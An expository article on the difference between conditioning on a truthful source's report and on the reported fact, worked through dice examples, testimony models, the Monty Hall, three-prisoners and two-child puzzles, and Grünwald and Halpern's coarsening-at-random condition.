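# Conditioning on a source's report versus conditioning on the reported fact

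## What a report adds to the fact it reports

Conditioning on a report and conditioning on the reported fact are two ways of revising a belief after a truthful source has stated something. A listener who conditions on the fact asks how probable some further claim is given that the statement is true, while a listener who conditions on the report asks how probable that claim is given that the source made the statement. The answers can differ even when the source never lies, because a source usually has several true things it could say, and its choice among them may depend on facts it does not state. The best-known case is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a door. The same problem arises whenever somebody selects facts to make a case, as a barrister, a salesman or a campaigner on the dangers of AI might.

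Someone who learns only that a fair die landed on an even number should give a six a probability of 1/3, since 2, 4 and 6 are equally likely. Now suppose a speaker reports the roll using a rule the listener knows. The speaker says "less than five" for any roll below five, and says "odd" for a five and "even" for a six. If the speaker says "even", the listener should be certain that the roll is a six, because the speaker would have described a 2 or a 4 as "less than five". A listener who conditions only on the roll being even would wrongly give the six a probability of 1/3, even though the report is true.

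### Belief, odds and the likelihood ratio

Probability here means the listener's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 if she is sure it is false to 1 if she is sure it is true. Before anyone speaks, her degree of belief that the die shows a six is 1/6. She revises it by conditioning, which means discarding every possibility the evidence rules out and rescaling the rest. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, written P(H|E), is then P(H and E) divided by P(E). The probability of a six given an even roll is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

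The same sum is often easier in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. A six starts at odds of 1/5, or one to five. Evidence then acts by multiplication:

odds of H given E = prior odds of H × P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If the roll is a six, it is certainly even, and if it is one of the other five numbers, the probability that it is even is 2/5. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 2/5, or 2.5, so odds of 1/5 become odds of 1/2, which is again a probability of 1/3. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of H, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

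### The reporting ratio

X is the reported fact (the roll is even), R is the report (this speaker said "even" on this occasion), and H is the hypothesis the listener cares about (the roll is a six). The listener has observed R, so she needs the likelihood ratio P(R|H) / P(R|not-H).

If the source is truthful, R cannot happen unless X is true. The probability of R is then the probability that X is true multiplied by the probability that the source reports X when it is true. This holds under H, where P(R|H) = P(X|H) × P(R|X,H), and it holds under not-H in the same way. Dividing one by the other gives

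odds of H given R = prior odds of H × P(X|H) / P(X|not-H) × P(R|X,H) / P(R|X,not-H)

Without its last factor this is just the formula for conditioning on X. The last factor is the reporting ratio: given that X is true, how probable the report is if H is true, compared with how probable it is if H is false. Report and fact have the same effect on H exactly when the reporting ratio equals 1. (The exception is a fact that settles the matter alone. If X can be true only when H is, a truthful report of X proves H, whatever the source's reasons for mentioning it.)

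The source's protocol determines the reporting ratio. The protocol is the rule, possibly random, by which the source decides what to report in each possible state of the world. In the table, the die, the word "even" and the speaker's honesty stay the same, and only the protocol changes.

| Chance of "even" on a 2 or a 4 | Chance of "even" on a 6 | Reporting ratio for a six | Probability of a six after "even" |
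|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/11 |

Suppose a speaker mentions evenness on only one even roll in ten. This doesn't mislead the listener about a six if the speaker is as likely to mention it for a six as for a 2 or a 4, because the low rate then cancels out. In the bottom row, the speaker truthfully reports an even roll, which is evidence for a six, yet the listener's probability of a six should fall from 1/6 to 1/11. This happens whenever the reporting ratio is below 2/5, because it then outweighs the factor of 2.5 by which an even roll raises the odds of a six.

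The reporting ratio depends on both the report and the hypothesis. For the speaker who says "even" on every six and on a quarter of the 2s and 4s, the ratio is 4 for the hypothesis of a six. For the hypothesis of a 2, it is 1/4 divided by 5/8, or 2/5, which exactly cancels the fact's factor of 2.5 and leaves the probability of a 2 at its original 1/6. Because a speaker's habits may badly distort the answer to one question without affecting another, it makes little sense to call a source selective without saying what the selection is about. Statisticians have a stricter condition, coarsening at random, under which the ratio is 1 for every hypothesis about the die.

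### Total evidence

P(six|even) is 1/3 whatever the speaker's habits, but a listener makes a mistake if she uses that number when she knows more than that the roll was even. The requirement of total evidence is that a person condition on all the relevant evidence available to her. Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, states it this way and credits it to Rudolf Carnap, among others, in work of 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap counted the requirement as part of the methodology of induction. For Carnap, the probability of a hypothesis given a body of evidence was a matter of logic and did not depend on what anyone happened to know. Both 1/3 and 1 are logically correct for the die, each relative to different evidence, so the listener needs a further rule to decide which to act on.

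The older examples don't involve speakers. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Suppes (1966) describes a man named Jones who is between fifty and sixty, which gives him one probability of living another fifteen years, and also between fifty-five and sixty-five, which gives him a lower one. The usual solution is to combine the two facts and condition on Jones being between fifty-five and sixty. A truthful report makes this step simpler because R already implies X. Conditioning on R therefore uses the fact as well, while conditioning on X alone discards the information about who said it and when that speaker would have said something else.

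Suppes himself doubted that a separate principle was necessary. Deductive logic has no such rule, and he thought that coherent degrees of belief, attached to the right moment in time, were enough. Schurz attributes to him and to Carl Hempel the argument that if a person is certain of some evidence F, her probability for F is 1, and the axioms of probability then make her probability for any H equal to P(H|F). This dispute makes no difference to how reports are treated, because a listener who is certain that the speaker said "even" has given R a probability of 1, and coherence alone then makes her probability for six equal to P(six|R).

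Schurz considers the coherence argument too weak for real people, who estimate probabilities by recalling a few facts and could always leave out an unwelcome one. He bases the requirement on a proof by the statistician I. J. Good, which he illustrates with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain tomorrow is 20%. It rises to 95% if the barometer has fallen and drops to 15% if it has not. Carrying the umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Without a barometer, carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so it is better to leave it at home.

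Good's proof has two steps. First, if a person will do the same thing whatever the barometer shows, her expected value after looking, averaged over the two possible readings, equals her expected value before. Second, she can act differently on different readings. If the barometer falls, taking the umbrella is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8, so she takes it, and otherwise she leaves it. Schurz's figures imply a fall on one day in sixteen, so this policy is worth 0.175 a day, against 0 for the best fixed choice. For any utilities, free evidence never lowers the expected value of acting well on it, and it raises that value whenever some possible reading would change the best action.

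In the die example, suppose the listener can take an even-money bet on a six each time the speaker who prefers "less than five" says "even". If she conditions only on the fact that the roll is even, she expects to lose two times in three and turns the bet down. If she conditions on the report, she takes the bet and wins every time. More generally, choosing the best action given each possible report does at least as well on average as any other way of responding to a source's words, including conditioning on the bare fact. This guarantee holds only if the listener has the right probabilities for what the speaker would say.

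As Schurz notes, the requirement lets her leave out irrelevant evidence, because it doesn't change the probability. A reporting ratio of 1 means that, once X is known, the fact that the source reported it is irrelevant to H.

### False reports and selective reports

So far the source has been truthful. If it can be wrong, the listener may hear R when X is false, and the probability of the report acquires a second term:

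P(R|H) = P(X|H) × P(R|X,H) + P(not-X|H) × P(R|not-X,H)

The likelihood ratio of the report is this sum divided by the corresponding sum under not-H. If the source is truthful, P(R|not-X) is zero, so the second term in each sum is zero and the earlier identity holds.

Philosophers who write on testimony have mostly studied the second term. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, model a witness who is one of two types, and the listener does not know which. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out the details. A reliable witness always gives the correct answer. An unreliable one is a randomiser, who says yes with some fixed probability *a* whatever the truth is. If the listener gives probability *r* to the witness's being reliable, then

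P(R|X) = r + a(1 − r) and P(R|not-X) = a(1 − r)

Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5, the default value in the literature. The witness then says yes with probability 0.9 when the answer is yes and 0.1 when it is no. If we ask this witness whether the roll is even, a yes multiplies the odds of an even roll by nine and raises the probability of a six to 0.3, slightly less than the 1/3 it would be if we were certain the roll was even.

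The same arithmetic applies in forensic science, with much larger numbers. Biedermann, in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, links a hypothesis (two traces come from the same source), a fact (their features correspond) and an examiner's report of that fact. If γ is the probability that traces from different sources correspond anyway, and *f* is the probability of a false positive, the likelihood ratio of the report is roughly 1 / (γ + f(1 − γ)). For DNA, γ may be one in a billion. If *f* is one in a thousand (an invented figure), the report has a likelihood ratio of about a thousand, while the correspondence itself would have one of about a billion.

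In Biedermann's model, the report depends on the hypothesis only through the fact. Whether the examiner reports a match depends on whether there is one, and not otherwise on whether the traces share a source. This sets the reporting ratio to 1, which is a fair assumption for a witness answering a question that somebody else chose. As long as a yes is more probable when the fact is true than when it is false, errors of this kind can only weaken the evidence, so the report's likelihood ratio stays between 1 and the likelihood ratio of the fact. For the witness above, error could lower the probability of a six from 1/3 towards 1/6, but could not move it outside that range.

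Selection has no such limits, as the table of protocols shows, and it is also harder to detect. In the witness model, an improbable answer is evidence that the witness is unreliable. If the witness is asked whether the roll is a six, a yes lowers the probability that the witness is reliable from 0.8 to about 0.57, because a randomiser says yes more often than sixes come up. Checking the answers against the die would soon expose a randomiser, but years of the same checks would find no errors from the speaker who prefers "less than five". In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern assume that whatever the agent hears is true, and they still find that being told something can carry more information than the fact that it is true.

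Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives an example in which the gap is very wide. A coin lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and the two are equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky observes that the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker decided before tossing to report on those three flips, the reporting ratio is 1. Each head doubles the odds, so the listener's odds that the coin favours heads should be eight to one, a probability of 8/9. If the speaker always names every flip that lands heads, the report also implies that the other seven were tails. The reporting ratio is then 1/128, the odds are one to sixteen, and the probability is 1/17.

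## Monty Hall, the three prisoners and the two children

Some of the best-known probability puzzles give the solver a true statement but not the protocol that produced it. The solver has to assume a protocol, often without noticing, and the correct answer depends on that assumption.

The Monty Hall problem, the most famous of these puzzles, reached a wide public in September 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's question in her *Parade* magazine column. A contestant on a game show chooses among three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. She picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and asks whether she wants door 2 instead. Vos Savant said that she should switch. Tierney's New York Times report *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (1991) gives vos Savant's estimate that 10,000 letters followed. Most of the writers disagreed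 with her, and close to 1,000 of them had PhDs. They usually argued that two closed doors remain, so each must have a probability of 1/2.

### The host's choice between two goats

The letter writers would be right if the contestant had learned only that door 3 hides a goat, because that fact leaves doors 1 and 2 equally probable. But she also saw the host open door 3, so she has to consider how likely he was to open it for each possible location of the car.

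Suppose that he must open a door she did not pick and must never show the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he can open either, and q is the probability that he opens door 3. Each door starts at 1/3, so

P(car behind 1 and host opens 3) = 1/3 × q = q/3

P(car behind 2 and host opens 3) = 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

P(car behind 3 and host opens 3) = 1/3 × 0 = 0

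Conditioning on the host's opening door 3 then gives

P(car behind 2, given that host opens 3) = (1/3) / (1/3 + q/3) = 1/(1 + q)

If the host tosses a coin to choose between two goats, q is 1/2 and the car is behind door 2 with probability 2/3, which is vos Savant's answer. If q is 0, he opens door 2 whenever he can, so an open door 3 proves that the car is behind door 2. If q is 1, he opens door 3 whenever he can, and the two closed doors have a probability of 1/2 each. If X is the fact that door 3 hides a goat and H is the claim that the car is behind door 2, the reporting ratio is 1/q, so conditioning on X gives the right answer only when q is 1.

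Steve Selvin, a biostatistician at Berkeley, had set the problem in a game show fifteen years before vos Savant, using boxes and keys instead of doors and a car. His correspondents also told him he was wrong. Selvin replied in *On the Monty Hall Problem* (1975) that his solution rested on two assumptions: the host knows which box holds the keys, and he chooses at random when he could open either of two empty boxes. He also passed on Benjamin King's remark that the solver of such a problem has to make a subjective judgement about the host's behaviour as well as about the prior probabilities.

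Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, varies that behaviour by making the host tired. In his Monty Crawl problem, the host crawls from door 1 to the nearest door he is allowed to open. He reaches door 3 only if the car is behind door 2, so q is 0. A host who is only somewhat tired has a small q, and Rosenthal derives a probability of 1/(1 + q) that switching wins when this host opens door 3. If he opens door 2, switching wins with probability 1/(2 − q). Both probabilities are at least 1/2 as long as the host has to show a goat and offer a switch, so the contestant never does worse by switching.

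A popular argument for 2/3 doesn't use q. The contestant's first pick is wrong two times in three, and whenever it is wrong the host has to leave the car behind the other closed door, so always switching wins two times in three. This is true for every value of q, but it is an average over the doors the host might open. If q is 1, for example, the host opens door 3 in two-thirds of games, and switching then wins half the time. He opens door 2 in the other third, and switching then always wins. A contestant who sees door 3 open therefore has only an even chance of winning by switching.

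Morgan and colleagues used this distinction against vos Savant in *Let's Make a Deal* (1991). They thought she had given the right advice for the wrong reason, because the reader had asked about a contestant who has already seen door 3 open. Without an assumption about how the host chooses between two goats, they said, the chance that switching wins could be anything from 1/2 to 1. Vos Savant defended herself, and several critics accused Morgan and colleagues of altering her wording and misreading what she meant. Morgan and colleagues later agreed that it was natural to suppose that the host chooses at random. Doors 2 and 3 are then interchangeable, so switching has the same chance of winning whichever one he opens, and that chance must equal the average, 2/3. Both sides could accept the formula, but they disagreed about which value of q a reader of *Parade* was entitled to assume.

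Another common but mistaken argument is that the contestant already knew the host would show her a goat, so seeing one cannot change the probability that the car is behind door 1. Tierney's newspaper printed this explanation beside his report. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, refute it with the example of a host who avoids door 2 because its latch is stiff. The contestant still knows that he will show her a goat, but when he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2. She did not know which door he would open, and his choice is evidence about the car whenever q differs from 1/2.

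### Hosts who might have done something else

In Rosenthal's Monty Fall problem, the host slips on a banana peel and knocks open door 3, which happens to hide a goat. He was equally likely to hit door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so the car is still equally likely to be behind either one, and switching wins half the time.

The host's knowledge matters more as the number of boxes grows. Selvin's letter includes a formula by D. L. Ferguson for a host who opens p of n boxes, all of which he knows to be empty. Switching to another closed box then wins with probability (n − 1)/[n(n − p − 1)]. If he opens 98 of 100 boxes, this is 99/100. If he opened 98 at random and all of them happened to be empty, it would be 1/2. All 98 would be empty only one time in fifty, and in half of those cases the contestant's own box would hold the keys.

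Pynes, in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, argues that Rosenthal has misidentified the crucial assumption and that Monty Fall is logically equivalent to the original problem. The two would be equivalent if a fall could never expose the car. But Rosenthal's host opens the door by accident and it "just happens" not to hide the car, which suggests that it could have, and on that reading the correct answer is 1/2.

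Monty Hall himself noticed a different gap in the problem when he played the game with Tierney at his dining table. Tierney won four cars in ten rounds by sticking and eight in ten by switching. Hall then reread vos Savant's column, saw that it didn't oblige him to offer a switch, and won the next eight rounds. He opened Tierney's door at once if it hid a goat and let him switch only if it hid the car, so switching could never win.

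The advice to switch can also fail with a less extreme host. Suppose he shows a goat and offers a switch to every contestant who has picked the car, but only to a fraction m of those who have not, and chooses at random when he has two goats to show. Switching then wins with probability 2m/(2m + 1). This is 2/3 if he makes the offer to everybody and 1/2 if he makes it to only half of those who picked wrongly, and it approaches zero as m approaches zero.

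In every row of the table below, the contestant has picked door 1. She then sees door 3 open with a goat behind it, and she is offered the chance to switch. The middle columns give the probability of this outcome if the car is behind door 1 and if it is behind door 2.

| Host's protocol | If the car is behind door 1 | If the car is behind door 2 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must show a goat, chooses at random between two | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
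| Must show a goat, opens door 3 if he can | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Must show a goat, opens door 2 if he can | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 at random, even if it hides the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Offers a switch only if door 1 is right | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a switch only if door 1 is wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only in what the host might have done instead, such as opening another door, exposing the car or making no offer. *Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* (Mueser and Granberg, 1999) sets out the "host's protocol" that produces 2/3 and points out that the usual statement of the problem specifies none of it.

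### The three prisoners

Martin Gardner had published a problem with the same structure in Scientific American, in the column reprinted as *Probability and Ambiguity* (1959). A governor has picked one of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, at random for a pardon. The warden knows which one but may not say. Prisoner A asks him to name one of the other two who will die, and to toss a coin to choose between them if both will. The warden names B. Prisoner A is pleased because only he and C could now be pardoned, so he thinks his chance has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

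The pardon corresponds to the car, A to the door the contestant picked, and the warden to the host. The warden cannot name A or the man with the pardon. If q is the probability that the warden names B when A has the pardon, then after the warden names B, C's chance of having the pardon is 1/(1 + q) and A's is q/(1 + q). The warden's coin flip makes q equal to 1/2, so A's chance stays at 1/3 and C's rises to 2/3. If the warden named B only when he had to, q would be 0, and A would know on hearing B's name that he was certain to die.

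Gardner's version gives the protocol in full. If C had been the one to ask, on the same terms, and had been told that B will die, C's chance of survival would be 1/3 and A's would be 2/3. The reported fact is the same in both cases, and the only difference is who asked.

A's reasoning must also be wrong because it would raise his chance to 1/2 whichever name the warden gave, so A could have raised it without asking. He treats "B will die" and "C will die" as mutually exclusive, but both are true when A has the pardon, so conditioning on each in turn counts that case twice. The warden's answers are mutually exclusive because he gives only one name, so A's chances after the two possible answers must average out to 1/3.

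### The two children

Gardner posed the other classic problem in May 1959. Mr Smith has two children, and at least one of them is a boy. What is the probability that both are boys? If boys and girls are equally likely, there are four equally probable families in order of birth: boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy and girl-girl. Gardner's solution conditions on the fact that at least one child is a boy, which eliminates girl-girl. Only one of the remaining three families has two boys, so his answer was 1/3.

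Now suppose that Mr Smith supplies the information himself. If he has two boys, he is certain to say "at least one is a boy", and if he has one of each he says it with probability s. Two boys have a prior probability of 1/4 and a mixed pair 1/2, so after he has spoken the probability of two boys is

(1/4) / (1/4 + s/2) = 1/(1 + 2s)

When a father of two mentions a boy, the probability that he has two boys depends on s, the probability that he would mention a boy if he had one of each. If he is honest and was asked "is at least one a boy?", he would have to say yes with one of each, so s is 1 and the probability of two boys is 1/3. If he mentions the sex of a randomly chosen child, s is 1/2 and the probability of two boys is also 1/2. If he would have mentioned a girl whenever he had one, s is 0 and he must have two boys.

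People can also reveal the information through their actions. In *Variations on the two-child problem*, Börgers and Nour Eddine (2023) describe a parents' meeting at which the principal asks families with boys to go to another room. When Mr Smith gets up, he in effect answers yes to whether he has a boy, so the probability that he has two boys is 1/3. Suppose instead that a neighbour meets him out walking with his son. If he picks a child at random for the walk, the probability is 1/2, because he is twice as likely to be with a boy if he has two boys than if he has one. If he would never take a girl on a walk, seeing him with a boy shows only that he has at least one, and the probability is again 1/3.

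The argument that showed prisoner A's mistake also applies to the two children. Suppose every parent of two has to say either "at least one is a boy" or "at least one is a girl". If the probability that the children were of the same sex were 1/3 after each statement, then only a third of two-child families would have children of the same sex, but half of them do.

Gardner later corrected his solution, accepting that the answer depends on how the information was revealed. Khovanova (2011), in *Martin Gardner's Mistake*, regrets that the original solution is still better known than the correction. Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, concluded from a family of such problems that the probability model has to represent both the reported outcome and the statistical experiment that yielded it. A model whose only states are the four families cannot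 represent the difference between a father who answers a question and one who volunteers a remark.

### A boy born on a Tuesday

In 2010 the puzzle designer Gary Foshee told an audience at the Gathering for Gardner, a convention in Gardner's honour, that he had two children and that one was a boy born on a Tuesday. He asked for the probability that he had two boys and gave the answer 13/27. Futility Closet's *Calendar Boy* (2021) sets out his count. Each child is one of 14 equally likely combinations of sex and weekday, so there are 196 possible pairs, of which 27 include a boy born on a Tuesday. Of those 27 pairs, 13 are two boys (the 49 possible pairs of boys minus the 36 with no Tuesday boy), and the other 14 are a Tuesday boy and a girl.

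The weekday moves the answer from 1/3 almost to 1/2 because a family with two boys has two chances of including a Tuesday boy. Börgers and Nour Eddine compare this to holding two raffle tickets. Their own example is a boy named Adam, and if parents give a boy that name with probability p, the probability of two boys in a family with an Adam is

(2 − p)/(4 − p)

For a rare name this is close to 1/2. If p is 1, having an Adam is the same as having a boy, and the answer goes back to 1/3. For a boy born on a Tuesday, p is 1/7 and the answer is 13/27.

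This calculation again conditions on the fact. It fits a protocol in which someone asks Foshee whether he has a boy born on a Tuesday and he says yes. Suppose he instead picked one of his children at random and described that child. He would always say "a boy born on a Tuesday" if both children fit the description, and half the time for each of the other 12 pairs of boys and the 14 mixed pairs. The pairs of boys then have a total weight of 1 + 12/2 = 7 and the mixed pairs have 14/2 = 7, so the probability of two boys is 1/2. The Science News article *When intuition and math probably look wrong* reaches the same figure by assuming that neither sex nor birthday influenced the choice of family.

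A third possibility is that Foshee meant to talk about a son if he had one, choosing at random if he had two, and then added the day. The 14 mixed pairs then count in full and the pairs of boys count for 7, so the probability of two boys is 7/21, or 1/3. Börgers and Nour Eddine describe a similar case in which the government orders every family with a boy to send one to register for the draft. A boy turns up and gives his name as Adam. If the name is rare, the probability that he has a brother is about 1/3, but it would be about 1/2 if a stranger had instead met him on a walk with his father.

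A detail such as the weekday therefore changes the answer when it is part of the question, but not when the speaker has already chosen a child and would have named whichever weekday was true.

### Whether the wording settles the protocol

Some philosophers and mathematicians think this makes too much of loose wording. Fallis and Lewis agree that the *Parade* version leaves several things open: whether the three doors are equally likely, whether the host had to show a goat, how he chooses between two goats, and whether he had to offer a switch. But they think readers know how to fill these gaps from the conventions of puzzles. By convention, the events in the story happen every time anybody plays, and possibilities with no stated probability are equally likely. With these assumptions, 2/3 is the only correct answer.

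The letters to vos Savant support them. Few of her correspondents raised the host's habits at all, although Skeptic's *Dice, Mr. Smith, and Monty* attributes much of the opposition she met to vague wording. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, made a mistake about the intended problem when he told her that the sight of a losing door changes the probability of each remaining choice to 1/2. He later withdrew the claim and apologized. Bar-Hillel (2010), in *A Commentary on Mel Rutherford's 'On the Use and Misuse of the Two Children Brainteaser'*, accepts that small changes in the wording of the two-child problem can change the correct answer, but finds in Rutherford's data that people's intuitive answers are systematically wrong even when the wording allows only one correct answer.

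The objection is sound as a claim about the Monty Hall puzzle, but it would have been poor advice to a contestant on the real show. According to Tierney, Hall did not have to offer the switch and usually didn't, and he had told Selvin in 1975 that a contestant could not exchange a box once the first one had turned out to be empty. A viewer who had learned the host's protocol by watching would have had good reason to distrust an offer. Gardner told Tierney that the problem was not well formed unless the host had to open an empty door and offer the switch. The statistician Persi Diaconis said that, strictly, nobody could answer it "without knowing the motivation of the host".

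The two-child problem has no comparable convention. Its textbook answer of 1/3 comes from conditioning on the fact, the same method that gives 1/2 for Monty Hall, where textbooks reject it. A reader who had learned from Monty Hall to ask why the host opened that door would naturally ask why Mr Smith mentioned a boy. *Conditional Probability and "He Said, She Said"*, an essay on Khovanova's blog, argues that when the problem gives no prompt for the father's remark, 1/3 requires an unlikely story in which somebody asked him whether he had at least one son and insisted on a yes or a no. *Hype about conditional probability puzzles*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, raises the same objection to the Tuesday boy problem. The audience's evidence was that Foshee said he had a boy born on a Tuesday, so a solution needs a model of what else he might have said.

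## Naive and sophisticated conditioning

In *Updating Probabilities* (2003), Grünwald and Halpern give a general way to model what a truthful source might have said. They also work out when a listener can skip this model and condition on the reported fact.

### Worlds, observations and runs

A world specifies everything the listener is uncertain about. The Monty Hall problem has three worlds, one for each door the car could be behind. An observation is a set of worlds. When the host opens door 3 and shows a goat, the contestant observes {1, 2}, meaning that the car is behind door 1 or door 2. A run pairs a world with the observation the listener makes in it. Observations are accurate, so the world in a run always belongs to the observation it is paired with.

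If the contestant has picked door 1 and the host must show her a goat behind one of the others, there are four runs:

(1, {1, 2}): the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 3

(1, {1, 3}): the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 2

(2, {1, 2}): the car is behind door 2 and the host opens door 3

(3, {1, 3}): the car is behind door 3 and the host opens door 2

No run contains {2, 3}, because the host may not open door 1.

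Grünwald and Halpern call the set of worlds the naive space and the set of runs the sophisticated space. A listener who conditions naively on an observation U discards the worlds outside U and rescales the rest. For each world w in U,

P(w|U) = P(w) / P(U)

A listener who conditions in the sophisticated way discards every run in which she would have observed something other than U. If P(report U|w) is the probability that she observes U when the true world is w, then

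P(w|report U) = P(w) × P(report U|w) / P(report U)

After door 3 opens, naive conditioning leaves worlds 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each. Sophisticated conditioning leaves the runs (1, {1, 2}) and (2, {1, 2}), which have prior probabilities q/3 and 1/3, so door 2 has probability 1/(1 + q), as before.

The naive space is attractive because it is small. Grünwald and Halpern imagine a computer that tracks which of 100 people have a disease. The naive space already has 2^100 worlds, and the sophisticated space pairs each world with every true statement someone might make about it, such as "at least seven people are ill". The listener may also have little idea how likely each statement is to be made. She would therefore like to know when the naive space gives the right answer.

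### Coarsening at random

For any observation U that the listener might make, the two kinds of conditioning agree on every world in U exactly when P(report U|w) is the same for all the worlds in U that have a positive prior probability. To prove this, divide the sophisticated formula by the naive one:

P(w|report U) / P(w|U) = P(report U|w) × P(U) / P(report U)

The two agree about w when this ratio is 1, that is, when P(report U|w) equals P(report U)/P(U). That value doesn't depend on w, so if the two agree about every w in U, P(report U|w) must be the same for every w in U.

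Conversely, suppose P(report U|w) has the same value c for every world in U. The total probability of the report is the sum of P(w) × c over those worlds, which is c × P(U). So c equals P(report U)/P(U), the ratio above is 1, and the two kinds of conditioning agree.

This condition is called coarsening at random, or CAR. Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin formulated it in 1991 for incomplete data, and Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins developed it in 1997. They pictured a mechanism that coarsens the exact truth into a set of possibilities. Under CAR, the chance of getting a particular set doesn't depend on which of its members is the truth. Grünwald and Halpern credit the equivalence to the 1997 paper, but *Ignorability for categorical data* (Jaeger 2005) identifies an error in its proof. The 1997 paper required this chance to be the same even for worlds with a prior probability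 of zero, and the equivalence fails under that stronger requirement.

CAR makes the reporting ratio 1 for every hypothesis about the world. Without CAR, the ratio may still be 1 for the hypothesis that interests the listener. Suppose a speaker always says "even" when a die shows a 2, never when it shows a 4, and half the time when it shows a 6. A listener who hears "even" should give a 6 a probability of 1/3, as naive conditioning does. But she should give a 2 a probability of 2/3 and a 4 a probability of zero, while naive conditioning gives each of them 1/3.

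### When reports overlap

If a source's possible reports never overlap, CAR holds, because each world is consistent with only one report and a truthful source must give that report with probability 1. This is why we can condition on the reported fact when a source truthfully answers yes or no to a question fixed in advance. Grünwald and Halpern prove that no other set of possible reports guarantees CAR for every prior and every protocol.

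Selection can depend on the facts and still be harmless if the possible records don't overlap. In *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (2005), Jaeger describes a clinic that gives patients a second test only if the first is positive. Whether the second result is missing therefore depends on the patient's health. But the clinic can produce only three records (negative, positive then negative, and positive then positive). Because these don't overlap, a doctor can condition on the record as it stands.

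The same point prevents a regress. Jaeger shows that a listener who has moved from worlds to runs doesn't need a still larger space to describe how she came to observe one set of runs and not another. Each run contains exactly one observation, so the sets of runs she could observe never overlap, and CAR holds for them automatically.

In the standard Monty Hall problem, the two possible reports, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, overlap at world 1. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to report {1, 2}, so CAR requires him to report {1, 2} with probability 1 in world 1 as well. By the same reasoning, CAR requires him to report {1, 3} with probability 1 in world 1. He can't do both, so no protocol makes naive conditioning right for both reports. If the host opens door 3 whenever he can, CAR holds for {1, 2}, and 1/2 is the right answer when he opens door 3, but CAR fails for {1, 3}.

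*Robust Probability Updating* (2015), a later paper that Grünwald co-wrote, gives a version of the same problem with a die. The speaker says either that the roll is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, and tosses a fair coin to decide when both are true. A listener who hears {1, 2, 3, 4} and conditions naively gives each of the four numbers probability 1/4. She should give 1/3 each to 1 and 2 and only 1/6 each to 3 and 4, because when the roll is 3 or 4, the speaker reports the other set half the time. A biased coin wouldn't restore CAR, since a 1 forces one report and a 5 forces the other.

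Now suppose the host opens one of the two goat doors at random, even if it is the one the contestant picked. Jaeger makes this natural by having the contestant choose a door without telling the host. There are three possible reports, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and each world belongs to two of them. The host gives each report with probability 1/2 in both of the worlds it contains, so CAR holds. If he opens door 3, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2, and the contestant gains nothing by switching.

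### How demanding the condition is

Overlapping reports can thus satisfy CAR, but the example with three pairs of doors does so only if the coin is fair. Let x, y and z be the probabilities with which the host reports {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} when they are true. CAR requires x + y = 1, x + z = 1 and y + z = 1, so each must be 1/2. Suppose he instead opens the higher-numbered of the two goat doors with probability 0.6. When he opens door 2, the car is behind door 3 with probability 0.6, but naive conditioning still gives 0.5.

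CAR holds much more easily in Rosenthal's Monty Fall problem. A host who falls against door 3 reveals whether the car is behind it, and likewise for door 2. CAR holds as long as the direction of his fall doesn't depend on where the car is, even if he is far more likely to fall one way than the other.

Grünwald and Halpern describe the general procedure behind this example. Somebody picks a question by any random method that doesn't depend on the true state of the world, and the source then gives the true answer. The possible answers to each question must cover every world without overlapping, though answers to different questions may overlap. Statisticians call such data coarsened completely at random. The host who chooses between three pairs of doors satisfies CAR, but his protocol doesn't follow this procedure, because no two of the pairs form the possible answers to one question.

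CAR cannot hold in many arrangements. Under CAR, each report has the same probability in every world where it is true, and the probabilities of the reports possible in any one world must add up to 1. Jaeger derives a test from this. If every report possible in one world is also possible in another, and the second world allows a further report, the two sums can't both be 1. Monty Hall fails this test because world 2 allows only {1, 2}, while world 1 also allows {1, 3}.

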